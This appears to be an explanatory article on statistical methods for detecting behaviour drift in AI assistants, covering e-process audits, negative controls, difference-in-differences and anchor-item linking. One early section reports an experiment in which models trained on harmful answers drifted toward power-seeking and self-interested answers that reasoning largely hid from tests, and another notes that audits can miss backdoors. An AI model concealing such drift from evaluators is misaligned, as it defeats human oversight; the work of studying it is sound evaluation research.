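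Each comparison paired replies to the same question in the same wording, before and after. Kaplan calculated the confidence intervals by resampling whole questions. Each of 10,000 rounds drew 30 questions at random from the 30, allowing repeats, kept all the wordings of each question together, and recalculated the difference. The spread of these differences gave the interval. Resampling single replies would have treated six wordings of one question as six independent pieces of evidence. In some comparisons, the true variance was up to three times what independence would imply.

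The smallest drift the test could detect depended on a model's starting rate of answers. With reasoning on, Qwen gave the aligned self-interest answer about 95% of the time, and the test could detect a drift of about 3 points. With reasoning off, or on Llama, answers varied more and the limit was about 6.5 to 11 points. For harmful requests, the limit was 11 to 23 points. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so halving any of these limits takes four times as many questions. Published studies often report much smaller changes. To distinguish a misbehaviour rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9%, a study would need about 4,000 independent replies from each version.

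Kaplan reported how much drift could have gone undetected in the cases where he found none. With reasoning on, the version trained on 75% harmful answers was within 3 points of the version trained on correct ones. For the Llama version trained on correct advice, he could rule out only a change of more than 8.6 points from the original model. He calculated these bounds after the experiments and had not set a limit in advance, so they support "no change" less strongly than the rule in his September paper does.

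### Reasoning hid the drift

The 3-point bound was correct for the model as tested, but the same version, with the same weights, drifted by 30 points when Kaplan switched reasoning off.

| Share of harmful answers in training | Self-interest drift, reasoning on | Self-interest drift, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0 points | −5 points |
| 50% | −1 point | −15 points |
| 75% | −1 point | −30 points |
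| 90% | −9 points | −36 points |
| 100% | −12 points | −43 points |

The 5-point fall at the 25% dose may be chance, since the test could reliably detect only falls of 8 points or more, but the falls at higher doses are clear. Kaplan also measured power-seeking inside the model. At 75% harmful, this internal measure had moved 71% of the way to its value at 100%, so the training had changed the model even though its reasoned answers looked the same.

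A little reasoning hid most of this drift. In a separate run at 75% harmful, the drift was 21 points with no reasoning and 5 points after a few sentences of reasoning (at most 256 tokens). The model's reasoning was about as well aligned as its answers, so it did not seem to be planning harm and then hiding it. One possible explanation is that the harmful examples contained no reasoning and so changed mainly how the model answers directly. Another is that reasoning gives the model's original safety training more influence. Part of the effect arises because reasoning pushed every version towards 100% aligned, which left little room for differences to show, but that cannot account for 30 points.

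The reasoning setting is therefore part of the system under test when an evaluator compares waves. Suppose an update in February changes the weights, but reasoning hides the effect until the provider shortens the default reasoning in April. The answers will shift in April, and the evaluator will probably look for a cause in that month instead of February. Kaplan recommends testing with reasoning both on and off, where the service allows it.

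These results may not extend to other models or other kinds of questions. Only one of the two models could reason, most doses had only one training run, and Kaplan tested no commercial models or provider updates. His questions were about a model's own conduct, and nobody has shown that reasoning hides a changed estimate of a drug's benefit in the same way.

### Why checking every month causes false alarms

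When nothing has changed, a test with a 5% threshold gives a false alarm once in 20 tries on average. An evaluator who runs twelve independent monthly tests has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in the year. False alarms also become more likely when someone keeps adding answers to one sample and retests each time. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) simulated flips of a fair coin and tested for fairness after 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 flips. Testing five times instead of once raised the false-alarm rate from 5% to 16.5%. According to *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024), most ordinary tests are certain to give a false alarm eventually if someone keeps adding data and retesting without limit.

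One solution is to fix the number of tests in advance and make each one stricter. Another is an e-process, a running measure of the evidence against "nothing has changed" that the evaluator can check at any time without raising the error rate. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) explains it through betting. A gambler starts with 1 unit of money and, before each observation, bets that something has changed. If nothing has changed, every bet is fair or unfavourable, so the gambler's expected wealth never exceeds 1 and the chance of their wealth ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. The evaluator can therefore report a change when the wealth reaches 20 and keep the false-alarm rate at or below 5%, however often they check.

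Suppose many repetitions of the question in March established that 30% of the assistant's answers are 40% or higher. After that, the evaluator doubles the total after each answer of 40% or higher and multiplies it by 4/7 after each lower one. If the assistant has not changed, the average multiplier is 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 4/7 = 1, so the total does not grow on average. Five high answers in a row would still take it to 32 and set off the alarm. If the assistant now gives high answers 60% of the time, the total will reach 20 after fewer than 20 answers on average. The multipliers are likelihood ratios like the one for the heart trial. A high answer is twice as likely at a rate of 60% as at 30%, and a low one is 4/7 as likely.

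In the coin simulation, an e-process gave false alarms only 3.1% of the time, but methods like this, which allow stopping at any time, have lower power. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) notes that at any sample size fixed in advance, they cannot beat the best test designed for that size, and in practice they do worse.

### An audit that allows small changes

Richter, He and colleagues built an e-process for a regulator who has certified a model and can afterwards only send it prompts (*An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, ICLR 2025). The regulator sends each prompt to the certified version and the current one, and a scoring program rates the two replies, for example for toxicity. A small neural network turns the ratings into a multiplier for the running total. The network learns only from earlier batches of prompts, so the regulator never uses the same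 data both to choose a bet and to settle it.

Since almost any update changes something, the auditor can set a tolerance, ε. The test measures change as the largest average gap between the two versions' ratings that a network of this kind could find. It divides the multiplier for each prompt by e^ε, so the total doesn't tend to grow unless the change exceeds ε. If ε is 0, any detectable change counts.

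Richter and colleagues first set ε to 0 and tested versions of three open models whose safety training they had removed. For Llama 3, the test detected even the least altered versions almost 80% of the time within 2,000 prompts. When they compared each original model with itself, the false alarm rate stayed below 5%. A conventional test, repeated after every batch, gave false alarms in 8.3% of runs (2 of 24) on two of the three models. With numbers this small, the comparison supports the method less strongly than the theory does.

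For a more lenient audit, they measured how far Llama 3's toxicity ratings moved when they changed only its sampling settings and used that distance, 0.0038, as the tolerance. The test still flagged all five versions they had trained further on unrelated tasks. For translation, they based the tolerance on the effect of adding worked examples to the prompt. On a small model this gave 0.0072, and the test flagged a switch to Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model, in nearly every run after 100 prompts. On a much larger model the same method gave 0.0604, and the test detected no change in up to 600 prompts when they compared the model with a larger version of Aya. An auditor should therefore publish the tolerance and the reason for it along with the result.

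The comparison requires replies from the certified version, so if the provider might withdraw that version, an auditor has to collect them first. Richter and colleagues also warn that the test may miss a change confined to a few prompts, such as a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave only when a rare trigger appears. A changed answer about one heart drug would be just as easy to miss among thousands of general prompts, so the evaluator has to ask the assistant the drug question itself many times.

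## How do control questions separate new information from a changed model?

An evaluator can ask the drug question many times to show that the assistant's answer changed more than chance would explain. To find out why it changed, the evaluator has to look at the assistant's other answers from the same two months.

Epidemiologists have a similar problem. People who get a flu vaccine die less often in winter than people who don't, but perhaps they were healthier to begin with. The vaccine cannot prevent injuries, so if vaccinated people also have fewer injuries, something other than the vaccine probably explains part of the difference in deaths. Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen popularised this kind of check in 2010 as a "negative control". They took the idea from laboratory scientists, who, as Bots and colleagues explain, often repeat an experiment without a key ingredient; any effect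 that remains must have another cause.

In the assistant's case, the trial corresponds to the vaccine, the answer about the heart drug corresponds to deaths, and the answer to a control question corresponds to injuries.

### Four kinds of question

The exposed question asks for the probability that the drug lowers deaths after heart surgery. The evaluator compares it with two kinds of control question. A same-topic control is also about heart surgery but concerns something the trial did not test, such as whether a certain antibiotic reduces wound infections. Its answer may change if the provider tells the assistant to be more careful about surgery. The answer to an unrelated control, such as the migraine question, should not change in that case, but it may change if a new model gives higher estimates for every treatment. With both controls, the evaluator can see whether a change is limited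 to the exposed question, extends to other questions about heart surgery, or also affects unrelated topics.

A positive control is a question whose answer must change if the system has received the news. "How many patients took part in the largest trial of this drug in heart surgery?" has a new answer in April, and the assistant is unlikely to guess it. If the assistant still gives the old number, it probably has not received the news, in which case the trial cannot explain the rise to 80%. A correct number shows only that the assistant can find the trial, because it might search the web when someone asks about trials but answer the drug question from memory. The evaluator should ask the positive control in a separate chat, because its search results could otherwise put the trial into the conversation before the drug question.

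The evaluator should choose the control questions, and decide how large a change in their answers to ignore, before seeing any April answers. Epidemiologists often don't explain their choice of controls. Bots and colleagues cite a review of 184 papers with negative controls in which only 4.3% explained why the control should suffer from the same bias as the main result.

### Reading the pattern

| Exposed | Same-topic control | Unrelated control | Positive control | Most likely explanation |
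|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes | Steady | Steady | Changes | The news caused the change. The evaluator should still check its direction and size. |
| Changes | Steady | Steady | Steady | The news has not arrived. Something else affected only this kind of question. |
| Changes | Changes | Steady | Either | The provider changed how the system handles the topic. If the news arrived, it may have added to the effect. |
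| Changes | Changes | Changes | Changes | A general change, such as a new model or grader, affected everything. The news may have added to it. |
| Changes | Changes | Changes | Steady | A general change is enough to explain the result. |
| Steady | Steady | Steady | Changes | The system can find the news but did not use it, or the news was too weak to matter. |
| Steady | Steady | Steady | Steady | The news has not arrived. The system may be out of date but has not drifted. |
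| Steady | Changes | Changes | Changes | The news and a general change may have cancelled out. |

These readings can be wrong. Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023), in *Negative controls*, warn that a control can change because of a bias that does not affect the main result, and that two opposite biases can cancel out and leave a control unchanged. Suppose an update raises every medical estimate by 8 points, while a new instruction lowers every estimate about surgery by 8. The two shifts would cancel in the antibiotic answer, and an evaluator with no other control would conclude that nothing had changed. The migraine answer would show the 8-point rise.

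### Subtracting the change in the controls

Control answers usually change a little, so the evaluator needs to know how much more the exposed answers changed. Suppose the evaluator has 200 exposed questions, all about treatments with new trials, and 200 controls. In March the assistant answers every question twice, and the two answers differ on 6% of the exposed questions and 5% of the controls, which gives the noise floor for each group. In April the assistant answers again, and the evaluator compares those answers with the March ones.

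| | Changed between two March askings | Changed between March and April | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed questions | 6% | 30% | 24 points |
| Control questions | 5% | 13% | 8 points |
| Difference | | | 16 points |

Economists call this calculation difference-in-differences. It divides the 30% change rate among exposed answers into 6 percentage points from noise, 8 from whatever also moved the controls, and 16 from something specific to the exposed set. If we treat the four percentages as independent, the 16 points have a standard error of about 4.6, so the 95% interval runs from 7 to 25. Sixty exposed answers changed, and the calculation suggests that about 32 of them would not have changed with noise and the shared cause alone, but it doesn't identify which 32.

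The same subtraction works on the change in a single answer, and it can alter the verdict on the assistant's heart drug answer. The rise from 30% to 80% was more than the trial justified. But suppose the migraine and antibiotic answers also started at 30% and both rose to 38%. Subtracting those 8 points from the heart drug's 50-point rise leaves 42, exactly the rise justified under Bayes' rule. In that case, the assistant may have responded to the trial correctly, with the model update adding the extra 8 points.

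Subtracting a control's change adds error, because the control is noisy too. With the question asked 20 times per wave, the change in the heart drug's figure had a standard error of 3.2 points. Subtracting the change in one equally noisy control raises that to about 4.5 points. Subtracting the average change across many controls instead removes most of the extra error.

With many controls, the evaluator can also compare the change in the exposed question with the spread of changes in the controls. Bots and colleagues describe a version of this method in epidemiology, whose inventors used 37 controls for one problem and 67 for another. Suppose 50 control answers rise by 8 points on average, with a standard deviation of 9. A rise of 50 points on the heart drug would be 4.7 standard deviations above the average control and would need its own explanation. A rise of 20 points would be only 1.3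 standard deviations above, and several controls will probably have risen as much. The method gives fewer false alarms but misses more real changes, and it works only if the same disturbances affect the controls and the exposed question.

### When the exposed questions would have moved anyway

The subtraction assumes that, without the news, the exposed and control answers would have changed by the same amount, which economists call the parallel trends assumption. This assumption can fail if the provider edits safeguards on one topic only. For example, an April instruction to avoid firm predictions about recently tested drugs would change many of the 200 exposed answers and few of the controls, and the evaluator would wrongly attribute the difference to the trials. A same-topic control reveals such an edit only if the edit also affects that control, and this instruction would not affect the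 question about a long-established antibiotic.

Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, measured how unevenly an update can spread. They trained open models further on narrow material and counted how many answers changed on about 12,000 multiple-choice and classification questions from eleven fields. After training on 2,000 medical exam questions, Qwen2.5-7B changed 22.1% of its medical answers and 9.9% of the others. Processing the questions in different batches, without changing the model, altered only 0.7% of answers. Training therefore changed answers outside medicine at about fourteen times the batching rate, and medical answers at more than twice the rate of the others. An evaluator who used medicine as the exposed topic and the other fields as controls would have found a 12-point larger change in medicine, although the training material contained no medical news.

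The evaluator can use such figures to test how fragile the 16-point result is. If the model update affected exposed questions three times as much as controls, it would account for 3 × 8 = 24 points, leaving none to attribute to the news. In Usama and Qadir's medical and legal updates to their two main models, the trained topic changed 1.5 to 2.7 times as much as other topics, after subtracting the noise floor. With factors in that range, about 3 to 12 of the 16 points could still be attributed to the news. Those models were small, and a commercial update may spread differently, but the calculation shows why the evaluator needs controls close to the exposed topic.

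Controls should also match the exposed questions in how firmly the model held its first answer. Usama and Qadir found that an answer outside the topic of a medical or legal update had a 50 to 60% chance of changing if the model had been almost undecided, and at most a 0.4% chance if it had strongly preferred one option. Questions about new trials are usually open, so settled facts make poor controls. The evaluator can use the repeated March answers to pair each exposed question with a control on which the model was about equally undecided.

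These changes may not show up in average accuracy. In the medical and legal updates, accuracy on questions outside the trained topic changed by at most 1.3 points, yet 7 to 13% of the answers switched between right and wrong. The evaluator should therefore compare answers question by question. This is harder when the system replies in prose, because the noise floor is much higher. In open-ended chat, changing the batching alone altered the substance of 11 to 21% of replies.

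If the exposed and control answers changed by similar amounts in the January, February and March waves, the assumption looks more reasonable for April. But *Using causal diagrams to assess parallel trends in difference-in-differences studies* (2025) notes that matching trends in earlier periods are neither necessary nor sufficient for the assumption to hold. An April edit can make the two sets change by different amounts even if they had always changed together before. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) recommends checking whether the earlier data could have revealed a difference, and reporting how large a violation of the assumption would still leave the conclusion unchanged, as in the calculation with the factor of three.

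### Other ways the subtraction can mislead

The news may also change the answers to the control questions. After April, the assistant might mention the trial whenever someone asks about heart surgery, and a trial that recorded infections as well as deaths would bear directly on the antibiotic question. The evaluator would then subtract part of the news's effect and underestimate it. Controls closer to the topic make the parallel-trends assumption safer but increase this risk, so evaluators have good reason to use both same-topic and unrelated controls.

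If a regulator issues a safety warning about the drug in the same week the trial appears, the evaluator can't use control questions about another drug to separate the two events' effects on the assistant's answers. The evaluator would have to ask about each event separately or give the assistant one document at a time.

The estimated effect of the news also depends on whether changes are measured in points or as ratios. *What makes a study design quasi-experimental?* (2025) explains that if two groups move in parallel on one scale, they usually don't on another. In the example, the controls rose by 8 points, or by a factor of 2.6. If the exposed questions had risen by the same factor, they would have gone from 6% to 15.6%, which leaves 14.4 points attributable to the news, compared with 16 by subtraction. The two results are close because the two sets of questions started at similar rates.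 If the exposed questions had instead started at 15% and risen to 39%, subtraction would still leave 16 points, but the ratio would leave none, because 15 × 2.6 is 39. The evaluator can avoid this ambiguity by choosing controls with a similar noise floor and stating the scale in advance.

### What happened during the 2024 US election?

*Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, by Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, used this kind of design on 12 models. The researchers wrote 573 questions and asked each in 22 versions, some with an added instruction or a statement such as "I am a Democrat". They ran most of the questions nearly every day from 23 July to 12 November 2024.

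The researchers divided the questions by what could change the answers. Campaign news could change the answers to the 415 "exogenous" questions, such as which candidate would win a state or how voters would answer an exit poll. The answers to the 158 "endogenous" questions should not have depended on the campaign. Of these, 45 were about election facts, such as the election's date or a candidate's voting record before 2024, and 113 were about the models' own policies and habits, such as whether a model usually gives short replies. Another 32 "baseline" questions came from standard tests of arithmetic, general knowledge and medicine. An edit to a model's election safeguards could change its answers to the 45 endogenous election questions but should not change its baseline answers, so the election questions correspond to same-topic controls and the baseline questions to unrelated controls.

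Eight of the models had no internet access. Perplexity's model searched the web by itself, and Cen and colleagues built search-enabled versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.0 Pro by connecting them to Google. Each of these three models therefore had a version with access to the news and a version without it. In September, for example, the search-enabled Gemini named Kamala Harris when asked which candidate voters trusted on the economy, while its offline version usually referred only to "the Democratic candidate".

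The researchers compared thousands of differently worded replies using a program that turns each reply into 384 numbers representing its meaning. They measured how far each day's reply was from the average of that model's replies to the same question. A lasting jump in this distance, which they call a step change, shows that the replies changed, but not whether they became more favourable to one candidate or more accurate.

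The offline models showed three step changes. The first, on 3 September, appeared in several Claude and GPT models but not Gemini, and the second came on 24 September. Cen and colleagues found no explanation for either. The third, on 2 October, was in GPT-4o and matched a known update.

On 3 September, models that could not read the news shifted clearly on predictions and exit polls but not on questions about the election process. In a search-enabled assistant, a shift on the questions exposed to news but not on the controls would suggest a response to news. Around 24 September, the offline Claude 3.5 Sonnet also shifted on exogenous questions but not on endogenous ones. On the 24th it declined to predict vote shares by income, and the next day it added that poorer voters may lean Democratic. Controls within the same topic therefore could not rule out a change in the system, so the offline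 versions were needed as a further check.

The researchers had requested fixed, dated versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, so a new version under the same name is an unlikely cause for those two. Rival companies also seldom change their products on the same day. The Perplexity model in the study switched versions on 3 September too, so the researchers may have altered their own setup that day. But they report no such change, and that explanation would also have to account for Gemini staying the same.

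An evaluator with search-enabled and offline versions of a model can compare them to estimate how much of the change came from search. If the exposed questions changed by 16 points more than the controls in the search-enabled version, and by 5 points more in the offline version, the difference is 11 points. The evaluator can attribute those 11 points to search only if the versions are otherwise alike. In the election study they were not quite alike, because the search-enabled versions had different instructions and a temperature of 0.1 instead of 0.

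A more serious problem arose because the researchers cut every reply off after 128 tokens to save money. Search-enabled versions often summarised the question first and reached the limit before answering it. As a result, many of their replies looked alike, and the search-enabled Claude appeared not to share the step changes of its offline version. In mid-October, the search-enabled GPT-4o's answers shifted on both exogenous and endogenous questions, which was evidence against campaign news as the cause. The researchers then found that more of its replies had become incomplete around that time, which could explain the shift. An evaluator can catch this problem early by recording how many replies are cut off in each wave.

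### A test with only one right answer

The choice of questions can make a change in habit look like a loss of ability, as happened in an earlier dispute. In the first version of their 2023 study of ChatGPT, Chen and colleagues asked the March and June versions of GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime. GPT-4 was right 97.6% of the time in March and 2.4% in June, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. Many people took this as proof that the model had got worse.

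But Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. They tested both versions on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers and found that the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". The March version listed the possible divisors and said that none worked, without doing the divisions. They concluded that the model's behaviour had changed but that the test gave no evidence of lost capability.

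Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers to their test. GPT-4's accuracy on the balanced set fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, when it labeled about 99% of the numbers composite. Always giving the same answer would score 50%, so the June accuracy was barely better than that. The March accuracy was much higher, which seems to conflict with Narayanan and Kapoor's finding, probably because the two groups chose different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor removed every number with a divisor below 30, while Chen and colleagues sampled from all composites, including even numbers and numbers ending in 5. A model that labeled numbers with easy divisors composite and all others prime could produce both results.

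Chen and colleagues also found a probable cause for much of the fall. Their prompt included an instruction to reason step by step. The March version followed it, in replies that averaged 638 characters, but the June version did not, and its replies averaged 4 characters. Without the instruction, accuracy fell by only 8.6 points between the versions, from 59.6% to 51.0%, compared with 32.9 points when the instruction was included. The 24.3-point difference suggests that most of the drop came with the change in how GPT-4 followed the instruction. The June version might still have been able to do the reasoning with a prompt that produced it.

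A learned habit can also change a model's answers to control questions. Usama and Qadir trained models to file science and technology news under business. In the training questions, "business" was always option C and "science and technology" always option D. After training, 82 to 84% of the changed answers on other topics moved to C and none moved to D, so the models had partly learned to prefer a letter. When the researchers shuffled the options during training, the share of Qwen's answers that changed outside news classification fell from 21.8% to 7.9%.

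The remedy is to include questions whose answers should move in opposite directions. For the heart drug, the evaluator can also ask how likely it is that the drug does *not* lower deaths. A favourable trial should raise one figure and lower the other. If both rise, the model has probably started giving higher numbers regardless of the question.

### Sorting questions by dated facts

Evaluators still have to decide which answers should have changed. For facts such as who holds an office, they can use public records. *TemporalWiki* (Jang, Ye and colleagues, 2022) automated this with monthly copies of Wikidata, a public database that stores facts in the form "subject, relation, value". Its program labelled an entry "changed" if it had a new relation or value since the month before, and "unchanged" if it was the same. The program then kept only facts that it could match to the text of Wikipedia,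 and changed facts also had to come from articles with new or edited text. For August to September 2021, these checks reduced about 1.2 million changed entries to 1,776. The researchers also kept 6,935 unchanged facts. A later benchmark, *TiC-LM* (2025), extends the approach to 61 months, with 10,000 changed and 10,000 unchanged passages for each. Monthly new questions also reduce the risk that the questions were in a model's training data.

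Jang and colleagues acknowledge that an edit to a database does not always reflect a change in the world. If an editor adds the birthplace of a composer born in 1850, the program counts an old fact as changed. An evaluator who used it as an exposed question would wrongly expect a new answer.

Start and end dates for each fact solve this problem. In *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) collected the full history of 1,342 facts about heads of government, sports coaches, chairs of organisations and owners of companies, and wrote 3,511 questions about them. They compare the correct answer at a model's training cutoff, the date its training data ends, with the correct answer now. They call a fact "drifted" if the two differ, so they use the word for a change in the world, not an unexplained change in a model.

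Whether a question is exposed therefore depends on the model. Suppose a provider replaces a closed-book model whose data ends in September 2022 with one whose data ends in June 2024. Questions about offices that changed hands between those dates are exposed, and questions about offices with the same holder throughout are controls. Elbadry and colleagues found between 241 and 985 exposed questions for each of seven pairs of open models. Offices that changed hands after June 2024 are also useful, because neither version should be able to name the new holder. If the new version does so anyway, it may have undisclosed later training data or an undisclosed search tool.

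The dated history also helps to interpret each new answer. Suppose A coached a team until 2020, B until 2023, and C since then. If the answer changes from B to C between the old model and the new one, the change is consistent with newer data. If it changes from C back to A, no new fact accounts for it. If the new answer is D, who appears nowhere in the history, the model may have invented it, but the history may also be incomplete or list D under another name.

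Even with good dates, changed and unchanged facts differ because some posts change hands much more often than others. Among facts that had changed before a model's cutoff, the past rate of change alone was enough to rank a fact that later changed above one that didn't about 71% of the time. A model's answers about such unstable posts may shift more easily, so the evaluator should match these posts with controls of the same kind, such as football coaches who could have lost their jobs that month but kept them.

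Before the April wave begins, the evaluator has to ask experts which answers the heart trial should change, and in which direction, because no database records when a drug began to look effective.

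## How do anchor items keep two rounds of testing comparable?

If an evaluator asks the same questions in every round, they can compare the answers directly, but no question set stays usable forever. Facts change, newer models get every question right, and questions that circulate online end up in training data. The evaluator then has to write new questions, which may be harder or worded differently. If the assistant answers 70% of the March questions correctly and 60% of a new April set, either the assistant has got worse or the new questions are harder. Anchor items, which are questions kept in both sets, help the evaluator tell which explanation is right.

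The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests samples of US students, ran into this problem in the 1970s. It reported the percentage of students who answered each question correctly and published some of the questions after each round. Haertel (2016) explains in *Future of NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessments* that NAEP never reused a published question, so the set of questions on each topic kept changing and averages from different years became hard to compare. Its long-term science series ended after 1999 because the questions were badly out of date and it was unclear how to write comparable replacements.

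### The 1986 reading anomaly

Keeping the same questions doesn't make two rounds of testing comparable if the test conditions change. NAEP reading scores for 9- and 17-year-olds fell steeply between 1984 and 1986. Rothman (1988) reported in *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* that officials doubted the result. Scores for 13-year-olds and in other subjects looked normal, and other organisations' tests showed no similar decline. These comparisons served the same purpose as control questions. Beaton, Ferris and colleagues (1988), in *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*, ruled out errors in sampling, scaling and quality control, but could not tell from the existing data whether changes to the assessment had caused the fall.

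NAEP had given the 1986 test 22 days earlier in the year than the 1984 one and had asked students more background questions. A review panel blamed such changes for the decline in scores, as Rothman reported in *NAEP’s ‘Anomaly’ Blamed on Changes In Test’s Design* (1988). One member, the Harvard reading researcher Jeanne Chall, dissented. She thought the decline was real and that a move away from phonics might have contributed. The panel's chairman replied that curricula do not change that fast.

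In 1988, NAEP gave both the 1984 and the 1986 versions of the test to samples of students. According to *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* (Rothman, 1990), the analysis in *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (Zwick, Beaton and colleagues, 1990) found that reading had declined only slightly between 1984 and 1986 and had recovered by 1988. The large drop in the 1986 scores probably arose because NAEP had asked the 1984 questions in a different context in 1986. The report advised, "When measuring change, do not change the measure." It also said that the results were not fully understood, and NAEP left the 1986 scores out of its published trends.

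For an AI system, the context includes the system prompt, earlier questions in the same chat, the reply format and the length limit. In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) tested the open model Qwen2.5-7B on 200 maths problems with a limit of 320 tokens per reply, and it solved 71%. When they raised the limit to 768 tokens and let the scoring program accept another answer format, it solved 93% of the same problems. An evaluator who made those changes between March and April would record a 22-point improvement in an unchanged model.

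### The Rasch model

To compare scores from different question sets, testing specialists estimate ability and difficulty separately. A plain average treats all questions as equally hard, which they almost never are, as Federiakin (2025), in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, points out. The Rasch model, named after the Danish statistician Georg Rasch, gives each test-taker an ability θ and each question a difficulty *b*. The probability of a correct answer is

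P = 1 / (1 + e^(*b* − θ))

The probability of a correct answer is 50% if ability equals difficulty, 73% if ability is one unit higher, 88% if it is two units higher, and 27% if it is one unit lower. Each additional unit of ability multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.7.

This formula uses only the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged. The zero point of the scale is therefore arbitrary, and software that analyses the March and April answers separately may put zero in different places. Cook and Eignor (1991), in *IRT Equating Methods*, explain how to put such separate estimates on one scale, which is called linking. One standard design in the textbook *Educational Measurement* (2026) uses an anchor test to link groups that may differ in ability. If the anchors are as hard in April as they were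 in March, any general shift in their estimated difficulties must come from the change of zero point.

Evaluators estimate how hard each question is by giving it to many models, because a wrong answer from just one could mean either that the question is hard or that the model is weak.

### One bad anchor can distort the link

Suppose the evaluator tracks the assistant's medical knowledge with 100 factual questions, then replaces 95 of them in April and keeps the other five as anchors. Each month, 100 other models answer the current set, and the software sets the zero point of its scale at their average ability. In April, four of the anchors look 0.2 units harder and the fifth looks 1.2 units harder.

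Four of the five anchors looked 0.2 units harder in April than in March, probably because the April group was slightly weaker, which made every question look harder by that amount. The fifth anchor asks which drug a guideline recommends first. The guideline changed in late March, but the answer key still lists the old drug, so up-to-date models are marked wrong.

The evaluator puts an April ability on the March scale by subtracting the shift in the anchors. The mean shift is 0.4 and the median is 0.2. Suppose the software estimated the assistant's ability at 1.3 in March and 1.5 in April. Subtracting the median gives 1.3, the same as in March. Subtracting the mean gives 1.1, an apparent loss of 0.2 units that is due entirely to one outdated answer key. A loss of that size would lower the assistant's chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 1.3 from 50% to 45%.

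When all five anchors are sound and their errors are normally distributed, the median's standard error is about 20% larger than the mean's. The median works only if most of the anchors are sound, because if three of the five drifted by the same amount, it would shift too.

To find the bad anchor, the evaluator subtracts the median from each shift, which leaves 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1.0. Whether chance could explain the 1.0 depends on the number of answers. The standard error of an estimated difficulty is roughly 1/√(*np*(1 − *p*)), where *n* is the number of answers and *p* the probability of a correct one. With 100 answers per month and a probability of 50%, it is 0.2 for each month and 0.28 for the change between months. A difference of 1.0 is about 3.5 standard errors, which is hard to attribute to chance. With only 20 answers per month, it would be 1.6 standard errors, and the evaluator could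 easily miss the bad anchor.

Yan, Tang and Shimada (2026) use the same reasoning in *Recovering Stranded Discrimination in Knowledge Tracing* to show how weak such tests can be. In one set of school data, a typical question had 48 answers spread over ten periods. A test would have detected a change between periods only if the question's rate of correct answers had jumped from 50% to 92%.

After removing the bad anchor, the evaluator recalculates the link and checks the remaining anchors again, because a bad anchor can make good ones look suspicious. All four sound anchors, for example, seem to be off by 0.2 when measured against the mean of 0.4. The evaluator should also read the removed question. An outdated answer key is a good reason to drop it, but if models now treat its topic differently, the evaluator should include that change in the results. Setting the removal rule before April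 and reporting the link with and without the removed item makes it harder to discard an inconvenient finding.

Anchors can also be chosen for their stability. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) does this for translated benchmarks (standard sets of test questions for AI models). Its anchors are the quarter of questions whose difficulty ranking varied least between languages, and it uses them to link each language to English. It then tests each remaining question for a shift, with a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among flagged questions to 5%.

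### Linking large and changing tests

The Duolingo English Test, an English proficiency exam, continually adds automatically generated questions to its bank. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (Jewsbury, Nydick and colleagues, 2026) links four quarters of the test's data, each with tens of thousands of questions and hundreds of thousands of test-takers. Its model also estimates how sharply each question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. This makes both the scale's unit size and its zero point arbitrary, so linking the quarters requires stretching the scale as well as shifting it.

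Their procedure discards the worst-fitting tenth of the anchors, recalculates, and repeats this up to five times. The final link gives more weight to anchors with more answers and, like the median, limits the influence of outliers. The resulting estimates of question difficulty correlated at 0.998 with those from a single analysis of all the data. This is good evidence that separate analyses of the quarters can replace the single analysis, but both methods would be wrong if most anchors had drifted in the same direction.

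Evaluators of AI systems can also link tests through shared test-takers instead of shared questions. A model with fixed weights can answer old and new questions in the same week without remembering either. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, used more than 3,000 models' answers to five benchmarks. They divided the questions into groups of at least 100, estimated difficulty separately within each group, and used the shared models to put all the groups on one scale. They found that the estimates carried over reasonably well to newer models and to model families they had left out.

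*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) placed 733 model versions on one scale, using versions that had taken tests from several periods to link the tests. The May 2024 version of GPT-4o, for instance, had scores on 17 tests from 2024 to 2026. The method assumes that a version's ability never changes, so a model updated under an old name counts as a new version. A downloaded model is safer to reuse across tests than a hosted one, provided the evaluator also keeps its software and settings fixed.

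*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) examined two links between benchmark versions. One involved METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete. METR had revised its test, and seven systems had results on both versions. On a logarithmic scale, the line relating new results to old ones had a slope of 1.206, with a 95% interval from 1.021 to 1.390. A slope of 1 would mean that the revision had multiplied every result by the same factor. Instead, a system that scored twice as high as another on the old version scores about 2.3 times as high on the new one, so no single correction factor can join the two series.

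The other link connected MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, to its harder successor MMLU-Pro using six systems. Costa found a slope of 0.98 with scores in log-odds but 1.31 with percentages, so the new test looks like a simple shift of the old one only in log-odds. MMLU-Pro also has different questions and answer options and requires more demanding reasoning, so even a slope of 1 would not show that the two tests measure the same ability.

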